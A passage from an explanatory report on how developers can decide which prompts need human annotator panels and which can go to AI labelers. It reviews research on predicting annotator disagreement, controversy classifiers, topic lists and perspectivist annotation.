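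The 60 set-ups combined five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting an estimate, and prompts with or without five worked examples. The team either asked the model directly for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. They converted each estimate p into a variance, p(1 − p), and measured how closely it correlated with the variance of the human votes.

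Asking for the percentage correlated better in 95% of matched comparisons. Counting repeated answers better predicted the majority label, but that task is different from predicting disagreement. A model that correctly predicts that most people will choose A may answer "A" all ten times, whether the majority is 95% or 60%.

The effect of reasoning depended on how the model was trained. Models trained with human feedback usually did better when prompted to reason step by step before answering. In the DeepSeek-R1 series of reasoning models, the largest was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and the smaller ones were trained on its outputs. On items where people were strongly divided, these models estimated the split better than their conventional counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Results were mixed on a random sample of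 items. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

The team read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a conventional model gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model accounted for people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with a single right answer may have caused this, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The finding matters for routing because a developer might choose a reasoning model for the job, believing it to be the most capable one available.

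All the methods did poorly on chatbot preferences. The best correlation on HelpSteer2 was 0.23, so the estimates accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people disagreed. The best prompted model reached 0.46 on hate speech. Worked examples helped on hate speech but made the estimates worse on HelpSteer2. Larger models tended to do better, although size helped less on the most divided items.

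Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models on thousands of human labels. These beat the prompted models on most of the emotion data and reached a correlation of 0.55 on hate speech, but their correlations on a random sample from HelpSteer2 were only 0.003 and 0.020. The team also tested them on HelpSteer2's most divided items, selected so that the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. There they came within about 10 percentage points of the true vote shares, closer than any prompted model, but a model that always predicted 50% would do about as well.

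These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be better at the task, but a 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Terra, in the study of Arabic comments below, shows little sign of it.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach uses several language models in place of a human panel. Each model labels the item, and the developer sends it to people if the models disagree. This needs no human labels in advance and costs a few cents.

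Predicting annotator disagreement from the text worked well in Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage concerns taxes or whether an advertisement attacks an opponent. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labeled 100 texts per study, using the same written instructions. They measured the models' disagreement on each text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that label it "yes". This measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

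In the seven studies where human agreement was higher, the average disagreement score among the 13 models was 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on texts that divided them. A score of 0.250 is close to an 11–2 split. In the other seven studies, the average rose almost as much, from 0.085 to 0.239. A separate group of 165 paid participants also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models.

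The disagreement in these tasks came largely from unclear texts and instructions. When the team rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. Clearer instructions wouldn't reduce a conflict of values over the discipline prompt, since they don't change which upbringing parents prefer. Differences between social groups were also unlikely to appear in the study, because all three coders were political science PhD students at the same university.

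Repeated answers from a single model are a weaker signal. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked each of four models to name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The entropy of each model's answers had a correlation of between 0.20 and 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels, against 0.47 for an existing small model trained on labels from the same dataset. The prompted models did best on emotions with explicit vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worse on those that a reader has to infer from context, such as approval. A single model's 40 answers differ only through random sampling, so they needn't vary the way answers from people with different histories do.

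A group of different models has more variety, but still less than a group of people. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models judge whether responses about drugs and weapons were safe. Any two of the models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. They cite earlier work finding that models disagree with each other less than people do on such tasks, so agreement among models is weak evidence that people would agree.

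The Community Alignment study supports this, since its 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. Model labelers that share a leaning may all choose the same response to the discipline prompt, even where many parents would choose the other. Disagreement between models is therefore a reasonable way to find unclear prompts and difficult factual questions, but it is least reliable where the models have all learned the same side of a dispute.

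### Text classifiers trained on votes

The most direct method is to train a classifier on texts and annotators' votes on them. Like a prompt classifier, it takes a single text as input and needs no candidate responses. Most of the evidence comes from work on offensive language, because researchers in that field have collected many datasets with several labels per item.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted the variance of people's ratings from the text alone. Their three datasets contained about 36,000 posts rated for offensiveness, 6,000 posts rated for hate speech and 106,000 comments rated for toxicity. Neither predicting the variance directly nor predicting the full set of ratings first was clearly better. The best correlations between predicted and true variance were 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and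 0.31 for toxicity. A classifier trained only on the share of people on each side of the scale's midpoint did almost as well (0.34, 0.44 and 0.29), so training on finer detail in the ratings added little.

They also separated mild disagreement from conflict between two camps, using a measure they call the opposition index:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of annotators who give low, high and middle ratings. If two of five people call a post harmless and three call it offensive, the index is 0.8. If one calls it harmless, one calls it offensive and three choose the middle, the index is 0.16. Posts with a high index were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated how divided people were. This is the most damaging error for routing, because items with two opposed camps resemble the discipline prompt most closely.

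In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested classifiers on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models in three ways: on the majority label, on the share of annotators who voted "sexist", and with a separate output for each annotator. They classed a comment as likely to be contested when the predicted share of "sexist" votes was near one half.

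A version with separate outputs reached the highest AUROC for finding contested comments, 0.672, on the Saudi comments. On the same comments, the version trained on vote shares reached 0.664, and a bag-of-words baseline trained only on majority labels reached 0.586. The baseline, which uses the words in a comment but ignores their order, scored between 0.586 and 0.600 across all the tests. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels raised the AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, though by at most 0.039.

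GPT-5.6 Terra did no better and had little success predicting whether any annotator would dissent. Its AUROC was between 0.536 and 0.620, whether the researchers asked it how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist or had it imitate each annotator from examples. Yet it usually predicted the majority label correctly, and did so better than any other model on every test set.

Disagreement is hard to predict partly because the labels are noisy. With three annotators, one changed vote can turn a unanimous comment into a contested one. When annotators judged a comment again, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time. If slips were independent and equally likely on every comment, this rate would make about one in ten otherwise unanimous comments look contested. The true figure is probably lower for clear cases and higher for borderline ones. No classifier can predict slips from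 the text, so the same classifier might have a higher AUROC in a study with larger panels. But larger panels would cost more, and the developer would still have the harder problem of predicting disagreement over responses that don't exist yet. None of these experiments tested a classifier on requests to an assistant without showing it any responses.

### What an AUROC of 0.65 allows

The best results on chatbot preferences and on Arabic comments are both close to 0.65. To illustrate what this means for routing, suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, 150 of them contested, and the detector's scores for contested and uncontested prompts follow two normal curves of equal width. The table shows the outcome under two policies. Under the first, a panel labels the 200 highest-scoring prompts. Under the second, the developer insists that people label at least 135 of the 150 contested prompts.

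| AUROC | Contested prompts among the 200 highest-scoring | Prompts that people must label to cover 135 contested ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 30 | 900 |
| 0.65 | 52 | 790 |
| 0.90 | 108 | 390 |

At 0.65, the detector sends 52 contested prompts to the panel, while random selection would send 30. That gain is worthwhile for a developer who can afford only 200 panel labels and wants to use them where people disagree. But 98 of the 800 prompts that go to the AI labeler, about 12%, are still contested, compared with 15% before sorting.

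With such a detector, the second policy requires people to label 790 of the 1,000 prompts, so the AI labeler can safely take over only about a fifth of the work. At a dollar per label and four labels per prompt, the cost falls from $4,000 to $3,160. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would cut it to about $1,560, but none of the methods above comes near that level.

Bazaid and Zubiaga found the same weakness with another measure, F1, which rises when a classifier finds more contested comments and falls when it raises more false alarms. Marking every comment as contested gave a higher F1 than 13 of the 16 results from their fine-tuned models. In the other three, the model flagged more comments than were contested. On the Egyptian comments, for example, one model flagged 56% when only 25% were contested.

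Combining several methods might help if they make different errors. For instance, a reward model responds to refusals, while disagreement between models reveals unclear instructions. But methods that share the models' defaults or the annotators' blind spots would miss the same conflicts.

### Whose disagreements the predictor learns

A predictor trained on one panel's votes learns what divides that panel. In the earlier example of groups M and N, a panel drawn only from M favored response A by 95 to 5. A predictor trained on such panels would mark the prompt as uncontested, and it could still have an excellent AUROC when tested on other votes from M. The test can't reveal that N is missing, because the training and test labels both come from M.

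One comment in Bazaid and Zubiaga's data shows how this could happen. An Egyptian commenter tells another woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators labeled the comment not sexist, so a classifier trained on their votes would learn it as an example of agreement. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled it sexist, as it did many comments that give religious advice on modesty. Bazaid and Zubiaga say their data can't show whether this is a bias in the model or a different reading of gender norms. Readers elsewhere might well disagree about whether the comment is sexist. Each dialect had two male annotators and one female annotator, and all nine were aged 20 to 31. The researchers didn't test whether the classifiers would work for anyone else.

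The datasets behind the reward models have larger panels, with 189 annotators for MultiPref and about 1,000 for HelpSteer2. Both recruited only English speakers, so a predictor trained on their votes can't learn what people who don't speak English disagree about.

Minority views can also get lost even when the panel includes them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting each annotator's ratings separately made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. For each standard deviation increase in disagreement, the squared error rose by about 0.025 on a scale where the full range of ratings equals 1. The effect is modest but consistent across datasets. The researchers had expected the amount of data from each annotator to matter most, but it did not, so collecting more labels from a dissenter may not be enough to correct these errors.

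Developers can reduce the problem by recording who cast each vote. Xu and Jurgens describe models that predict a disagreement score from the text and the annotators' demographic traits. Some can estimate disagreement for a particular subgroup. A developer could use such a model to estimate how a panel with a different mix of ages or religions would divide. However, the model can only make predictions for the kinds of people in its training data, and demographic traits are an imperfect guide to values.

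Oesterling and colleagues studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. In one, a user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies kindly and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The team also found that some people had misread the task and judged the whole conversation, including the user's words, instead of only the chatbot's response. With only three votes per conversation, a developer could hardly have distinguished differences between age groups from misreadings of the task. But DICES needed 43,050 ratings to cover 350 conversations, and the same number would have covered 14,350 conversations at three ratings each.

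The objection that the panel may not represent an assistant's users applies mainly to prompts that the predictor marks as safe for an AI labeler. If it correctly predicts a split, at least some people disagree, whoever the panel left out. But a prediction of agreement applies only to people like the annotators. The assistant's users may be very different, so the developer needs some other reason to believe that they would agree too.

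## Sorting by topic and by type of task

A developer can also sort prompts into categories and treat some categories as contested. The prompt about the child who hits his sister would go in a category such as parenting. If the developer has marked parenting as contested, the prompt goes to a panel, even if every response from the current model recommends talking things through. The category depends only on the prompt, so the developer doesn't have to guess how people would disagree about responses that don't exist yet.

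Some categories describe a prompt's topic, such as immigration or cooking, while others describe the kind of answer it calls for, such as a single fact or a piece of creative writing.

### Building a topic list

To build a topic list, a developer needs a source of topics, ratings of how controversial each one is, and a classifier that extends the ratings to new text. In *Controversy in Context*, Sznajder, Gera and colleagues (2019) took 3,561 topics from Wikipedia pages under edit protection, assuming that many would be controversial. At least ten crowd workers read each topic's description and marked whether people were "likely to argue about" it. The share who said yes became a score from 0 to 10. A third of the topics received no yes votes, so edit protection alone is a poor sign of controversy.

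Average agreement between pairs of annotators, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.53. Some of the disagreement arose because annotators associated the same topic with different things. "Pollution" seemed neutral to some but controversial to others, who thought of environmental debates. Averaging over ten annotators removes much of this noise. At this level of agreement, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives roughly 0.92.

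The annotators were predicting whether other people would argue, not giving their own opinions. Someone with no view on immigration can still know that it divides people. A small panel can therefore identify a dispute even if all its members take the same side, provided they have heard of the dispute.

In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to train a small language model that scores any text for controversy. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. On topics held out of training, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings. On 250 Reddit posts that two of the researchers labeled, its AUROC was 0.90.

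This is far above the roughly 0.65 reached by the best predictors of annotator disagreement, but the task is easier. The Reddit labels recorded whether a post mentioned a topic that people are likely to argue about. A model can do well by recognizing topics such as abortion or gun control, even if it can't predict how a panel would vote on two responses.

Such a classifier can also recognize some controversies on themes missing from its training data. Sznajder and colleagues tested this with 608 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and 608 random ones. They trained classifiers on all but one category, such as religion or science, and tested them on the one left out. One simple classifier was 78% accurate in this test, compared with 86% on an ordinary random split and 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because most of the random topics were nothing like the controversial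 ones. *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches* (2018) found that neural classifiers made more errors on borderline pages, where human annotators were unsure or disagreed.

### Rating questions instead of topics

Some questions about a controversial topic like abortion have undisputed answers, such as the year in which the US Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade. For *DELPHI*, Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues (2023) therefore collected ratings for 29,201 individual questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. Five annotators rated how likely each question was to provoke a strong emotional reaction from the general public, and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. The team called a question controversial if it averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings, and 2,281 questions (7.8%) met this threshold.

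"Does God exist?" is one of their examples of a controversial question. "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" isn't, because opinions differ but hardly anyone feels strongly. Asking about emotion therefore filters out many differences in taste. *Computational Controversy* (2017) gives some independent support for using emotion as a sign of controversy. In that study, 1,659 people annotated 5,048 articles, and emotion correlated with controversy more strongly than any of the other four aspects measured. But the emotion test would also filter out differences in need. For example, beginners and experts want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, but few of them feel strongly about it.

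Agreement among the DELPHI annotators was only 0.35 on each of the two ratings. By the same formula as before, an average of five such ratings has a reliability of about 0.73, so a different group of five annotators would probably have put many borderline questions on the other side of the threshold.

The data can also be used to check how well a language model does the same job. Before the human annotation, GPT-3.5 scored 483,007 Quora questions for controversy on a scale of 1 to 5, but it returned no valid score for 3% of them. Sun and colleagues sent the annotators about a third of the questions scored 4 or 5 and less than 2% of the rest. The last column of the table applies the share found in each sample to all questions with that score.

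| GPT-3.5's score | Questions with this score | Controversial share of the rated sample | Estimated controversial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,616 | 1.2% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 199,373 | 0.7% | 1,400 |
| 3 | 112,713 | 3.1% | 3,500 |
| 4 | 51,633 | 7.8% | 4,000 |
| 5 | 20,646 | 12.0% | 2,500 |

If a developer had sent only the questions with scores of 4 or 5 to people, that would have been 15% of the scored questions but only about half of the controversial ones. This estimate is rough because the samples with lower scores contained just 84 controversial questions. Current models would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but even a low rate of controversy among the many questions that look harmless adds up.

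### What people say when asked about values or controversies

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected different types of prompt by asking for them, rather than by classifying prompts afterwards. They asked 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to hold six conversations each with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to concern something important to the participant or representative of their values, and two had to concern something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

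The instructions changed what people talked about. Participants were more likely to discuss abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or the Israel–Palestine conflict in the controversy conversations, and popular culture, recipes and travel in the unguided ones. The values conversations were more often about religion, managing relationships and looking for a job. Relationships and job searches seldom appear on lists of controversies, but participants chose them when asked about their values. The discipline prompt is more like these topics than like abortion.

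The type of conversation also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in the controversy conversations but not in the unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Rankings also differed by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States than it did overall. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since the order of the top ten models varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants.

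These comparisons don't show whether groups disagree more about controversial prompts than about ordinary ones. Kirk and colleagues pooled all participants when comparing types of conversation, and pooled all types when comparing regions. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same answers. Some prompts were nearly identical, though. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within these clusters of similar prompts.

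A survey that participants took before the conversations gives clearer evidence about where people disagree. Most agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They differed more on whether a model should reflect values at all, rating the importance of alignment with values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

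Kirk and colleagues caution that the type of conversation doesn't exactly match how subjective a prompt is. A participant may ask a factual question about a controversial subject, or come across a disputed issue in an unguided conversation. A developer who used the types as labels to train a prompt classifier would therefore be training it on some wrong labels.

### Open-ended and contested prompts

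Another way to classify prompts is by how many good answers they allow. For Infinity-Chat, the dataset used in *Artificial Hivemind*, GPT-4o processed 37,426 short English messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It filtered out greetings and gibberish, then labeled each remaining message as having either one best response or several equally valid ones. This gave 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended queries. GPT-4o then sorted the open-ended queries into 6 categories with 17 subcategories, and a query can belong to more than one category.

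| Category | Subcategories and their share of open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content | Creative content (58.0%) |
| Brainstorming | Brainstorming and ideation (15.2%) |
| Open questions | Analytical (22.6%), hypothetical (22.2%), abstract (10.0%), philosophical (3.5%), ambiguous everyday (2.6%) |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial (2.5%), value-laden (2.3%) |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres (38.5%), communication styles (3.2%) |
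| Information-seeking | Concept explanations (23.6%), skill development (23.5%), problem solving (19.3%), recommendations (11.0%), personal advice (4.1%), decision support (2.2%) |

In a check of 100 open-ended queries, at least two of three people agreed that the query was open-ended in 89 cases. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels for the finer categories 74.7% of the time.

Whether a prompt is open-ended doesn't determine whether it is contested. One user asked for a sentence ending in "apple", a request with countless good answers but no conflict of values between them. "Is abortion wrong?" can be answered with a yes or a no, and people disagree about which. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 195 debates from a *New York Times* opinion series, selected with the aim of balancing question types, and 97 of them had clear sides for and against. A classifier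 that treats every yes-or-no question as closed would send all 97 to an AI labeler.

The developer's choice of property greatly affects the cost of labeling. In Infinity-Chat, about 75% of the sorted queries are open-ended, so a developer who sent all of these to people would save little. A developer who sent only the value-laden and controversial ones would send at most 3.6% of the queries. But GPT-4o might well classify the discipline prompt as personal advice or problem solving, and then it would go to the AI labeler. The 3.6% is also probably too low for chatbot traffic as a whole, because the dataset leaves out messages flagged as toxic or harmful, and people often disagree about whether a model should comply with those.

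Some classifiers look for subjectivity, which is broader than contestedness. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether the answers in 700,000 Claude conversations relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. The model classed 44% of the conversations as subjective, and human reviewers found 94% of a sample of its decisions accurate. At four labels per prompt and a dollar per label, having people label 44% of 10,000 prompts would cost $17,600, instead of $40,000 for all of them. But many subjective conversations involve no moral or political dispute. The values Claude expressed most often in them were helpfulness and professionalism, and "technical excellence" was also in the top ten.

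*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) used a classifier prompt that combines subject and type of task. It flags any message with personal or subjective content, including health, relationships, taste and plans, but excludes coding, translation and factual lookup unless the user's message makes the task personal. Under this rule, the request for a sorting function would count as objective because it is a coding task, whoever is asking. Skywork's labeling pipeline also tags data for objectivity and controversy.

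### Contested prompts that no list covers

The Community Alignment survey found that values affected people's choices on 60 everyday prompts about topics most people wouldn't consider controversial, such as productivity hacks. Kim and colleagues collected debates that included one on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five language models all gave much the same answer, which was to keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing sterility. Only two of the nine human writers took that position. Others argued that the country needs better education and enforcement on hand washing, that advertising keeps the obsession going, or that standards of cleanliness vary between cultures.

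Many prompts don't fit any category. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts in PRISM by similarity, 30% fell outside the 22 topics they found. GPT-4o suggested 314 categories for Infinity-Chat beyond the ones it was given. The developer therefore needs a rule for who labels prompts that fit no listed topic. If the AI labeler gets them, it will label contested prompts on topics nobody thought to list. If they go to a panel of four instead, and they make up 30% of 10,000 prompts, their labels cost $12,000, on top of the cost of labels for the listed topics.

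### Controversies in other countries and other years

The annotators for DELPHI were native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe, and they were instructed to judge how the public in the "Western world" would react. They could probably recognize a dispute about gun control, but might not know how strongly people in India disagree about caste quotas at universities. The topics people raise also vary by country. In PRISM, participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region.

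International surveys are a broader source of topics. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries said how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behavior, such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. For each issue, the team averaged the answers in each country and calculated the variance of those averages, a form of between-group variance with countries as the groups. A developer could mark the issues with the highest variance as contested.

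Using their figures directly has two problems. The team counted missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so a country where many people declined to answer looks more disapproving than it is. Country averages also hide disagreement within countries, which was larger than disagreement between countries in the Community Alignment survey.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether five language models could identify which issues divide countries, which would let developers skip the surveys. None of the models' variances correlated significantly with those from the survey. But all five models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the models that developers would use in 2026.

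Controversies also change over time. Sun and colleagues suggest giving every controversy label an expiry date. Kim and colleagues had two language models tag debates by how fast the natural answer changes, and excluded any debate that either model tagged as changing within about a year. A developer could use similar tags to decide which topics to review most often.

A trained classifier may keep up with some changes by itself. The one that Seckin and colleagues trained on Wikipedia data from 2019 gave high scores to posts about the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Those posts presumably resemble older political disputes. It's less clear that it would have flagged a question about face masks, which became a political issue in many countries only in 2020.

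### The same topic in different words

A list that marks immigration as contested treats every prompt about immigration alike. Seckin and colleagues' classifier gave different scores to two Reddit posts on the subject. It gave 0.67 to a post saying that Germany is planning to reform its immigration policies and that the United States should too, and 0.25 to one reporting that Germany will recruit workers from abroad to ease chaos at airports. It also gave 0.46 to "Why does sales tax exist?" and 0.23 to a visitor's question about why American price tags leave out the tax. These scores show that the classifier responds to more than the topic, but not that people would disagree more about the higher-scoring posts.

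Wording can also turn a neutral topic into a partisan one. Suppose one user asks how heat pumps work and another asks why the government is forcing heat pumps on everyone. A topic list that puts both prompts under home heating will mark both as objective. But a model answering the second user has to accept, challenge or avoid the complaint, and people will disagree about which is best.

A classifier that reads the full text can separate such prompts, but it may also react to changes in wording that don't matter. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave identical controversy scores to questions marked as duplicates in Quora's data in only 72% of cases. The scores differed by three points or more in only about 1% of cases, but a one-point difference is enough to move a question from the AI labeler to the panel.

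### Whose controversies the list contains

For *Controversy and Sentiment in Online News* (2014), 25 annotators in the United States rated how controversial 2,000 words were. The words were the most frequent nouns in a large sample of news articles, so the list left out subjects that the news rarely covered. The researchers included test words with known labels and discarded the ratings of annotators who disagreed with too many of those labels. This removes careless annotators, but it can also remove people who disagree with the researchers about what is controversial.

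The other lists have similar limits. Wikipedia's protected pages reflect what its editors and vandals fight over, and the DELPHI questions reflect what Quora users were asking by 2017. A developer who combines several lists will cover more disputes, but will still miss those that matter mainly to people who don't edit Wikipedia, use Quora or appear in the American news.

These omissions are easier to find and correct than the blind spots of a model trained on annotators' votes. Anyone can read a list of topics and notice that child discipline isn't on it, but a predictor's AUROC doesn't show that a group of annotators was missing. Correcting a list also takes little work. DELPHI took more than 5,000 hours, or about ten minutes per question, whereas a developer can add child discipline to a list by writing one line and having a language model check the existing prompts against it, for a fraction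 of a cent each. The discipline prompt then goes to a panel before the assistant has written any responses to it.

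## Keeping every annotator's label: perspectivist annotation

A developer can use a topic list to send the discipline prompt to a panel, but the list can't show whether parents actually disagree about the two responses. The most direct way to find out is to have many people label a sample of prompts, each with a pair of responses, and keep every label along with facts about who gave it. The votes show which of the sampled prompts are contested. A developer can then use them to train a prompt classifier, or to check one that works from a topic list.

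### Weak and strong perspectivism

Researchers who build datasets usually merge several people's labels into one by majority vote. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argued that this throws away useful information, and called their alternative data perspectivism. Three of the four researchers published a version under the same title in 2023, and Xu and Jurgens credit that version with formalizing the idea.

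Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels for each item but then combine them into one, for example by giving reliable annotators more weight. Under strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels and use them to train and evaluate models.

Suppose 12 parents label the discipline pair, and eight prefer response A while four prefer B. One weak perspectivist method that Basile and colleagues describe keeps the majority's choice only if the majority is unlikely to be due to chance, which with 12 people means a vote of at least 10 to 2, and discards all other items. This gives clean labels, but it would remove the discipline pair, the kind of example a prompt classifier most needs. A strong perspectivist would record the 8–4 split and who was on each side.

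*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that strong perspectivism doesn't deny that factual tasks have right answers. But people can still disagree about those answers. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who keeps every label therefore has to separate errors from real differences in perspective.

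In their January 2026 survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens find that researchers have moved from predicting a consensus label towards predicting how individuals or groups would label an item. Few predict the full spread of labels. The survey lists about two dozen datasets that include information about each annotator. Most concern offensive language, hate speech or irony, although PRISM and Community Alignment cover preferences between chatbot responses. Xu and Jurgens also criticize researchers for relying on the disagreement in existing datasets instead of designing the annotation to bring out meaningful differences.

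### Applying a policy or reporting a view

Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide what to ask annotators for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two options. Annotators can apply a policy someone else wrote, whether or not they agree with it (prescriptive annotation), or report their own views (descriptive annotation).

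To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 on the same scale. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech, and their agreement was 0.15. The control group seem to have relied on their own views, since the posts that divided them were much like the ones that divided the descriptive group.

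The distinction matters for AI labelers because a policy can settle the label even when the topic is contested. Suppose a developer consults parents and child psychologists and decides that the assistant must never recommend hitting a child. An annotator who then prefers a response that suggests a smack over one that doesn't has made an error, even if she sincerely believes in smacking. An AI labeler that applies the policy accurately can label such pairs more cheaply than human annotators. People who disagree about smacking should have their say when the developer writes the policy. Röttger and colleagues warn that the policy can neglect minority views if the people who hold them take no part in writing it. They also see an advantage in written guidelines, because outsiders can read and challenge them.

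However, few policies settle every pair. The ban on hitting doesn't help choose between the original two responses, an evening without television and a talk about what happened, because both comply with it. Human annotators will use their own judgment where the guidelines have a gap and reach different answers, while an AI labeler may give the same answer every time. So a developer can give an AI labeler the pairs that the policy decides, but should treat the rest as questions about people's preferences.

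Short instructions leave annotators the most to decide for themselves. A developer who asks which response is "more helpful" and defines the term in one sentence is in much the same position as the researchers with their control group. Annotators will mostly report their own views, but the developer may mistakenly think they are applying a standard and treat their disagreements as errors.

For each of 350 chatbot conversations, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared a diverse crowd's majority verdict on safety with the verdict of trust-and-safety experts, who also write guidelines for raters. The two differed on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse. The crowd answered detailed questions about harm, bias and policy violations, so some of the gap may come from people misapplying the criteria. But a developer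 who wants to know what the public considers unsafe can't rely on the experts' labels alone.

### Choosing prompts and people

For a prompt classifier, the developer needs descriptive labels on a sample of prompts. At least part of the sample should be random, because sampling only from a list of topics would miss contested prompts on other topics. If contested prompts are rare, the developer can add more from topics suspected of being contested. The DICES conversations came from a collection of 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, so they are useful for studying disagreement but not for estimating how often it occurs in ordinary use. The candidate responses also have to differ in the values they express, as in the Community Alignment survey.

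The developer then has to decide whom the panel should represent. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 raters in the United States, with equal numbers in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Equal numbers make it easier to compare groups, but the panel's overall vote is a poor estimate of the public's unless the developer reweights it. Every rater labeled all 350 conversations, so differences between groups couldn't come from seeing different conversations. Raters spent a median of two minutes on each conversation, or nearly 12 hours in total per rater.

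The D3 dataset contains 4,554 social media comments rated for offensiveness, divided into batches of 35. Each comment was rated by at least three people from each of eight world regions, so researchers can compare regions without asking anyone to label the whole dataset.

The DICES raters reported their gender, ethnicity and age group after finishing the task, and could decline to answer. Basile and colleagues recommend also asking annotators how confident they are in each label, which could help distinguish a firm preference from a guess. For the discipline prompt, knowing whether an annotator has children and how religious she is would probably be more useful than knowing her gender.

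### Separating carelessness from dissent

Keeping every label also means keeping the careless ones. Xu and Jurgens warn that disagreement in a dataset can come from confusion and fatigue as well as differences in perspective, so the developer has to remove careless labels without removing dissenting ones.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES raters, mainly people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues put attention tests among the training tasks, asked annotators to explain some of their choices, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. Such evidence doesn't depend on whether an annotator agrees with the majority.

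Many automatic filters flag annotators whose labels are unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that such filters are much better at catching people who click at random than people who always give the same answer. Yet most real spammers gave labels similar to those of good annotators, and the ones that could be reliably identified tended to repeat one answer. On subjective tasks, spammers were often less random than everyone else, so a filter that removes unusual annotators may keep spammers and remove sincere people with minority opinions.

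Even a reasonable filter can change the makeup of a panel. In DICES, filtering removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been less careful, but a developer should still compare results with and without the removed raters to check whether the filter created or erased a difference between groups.

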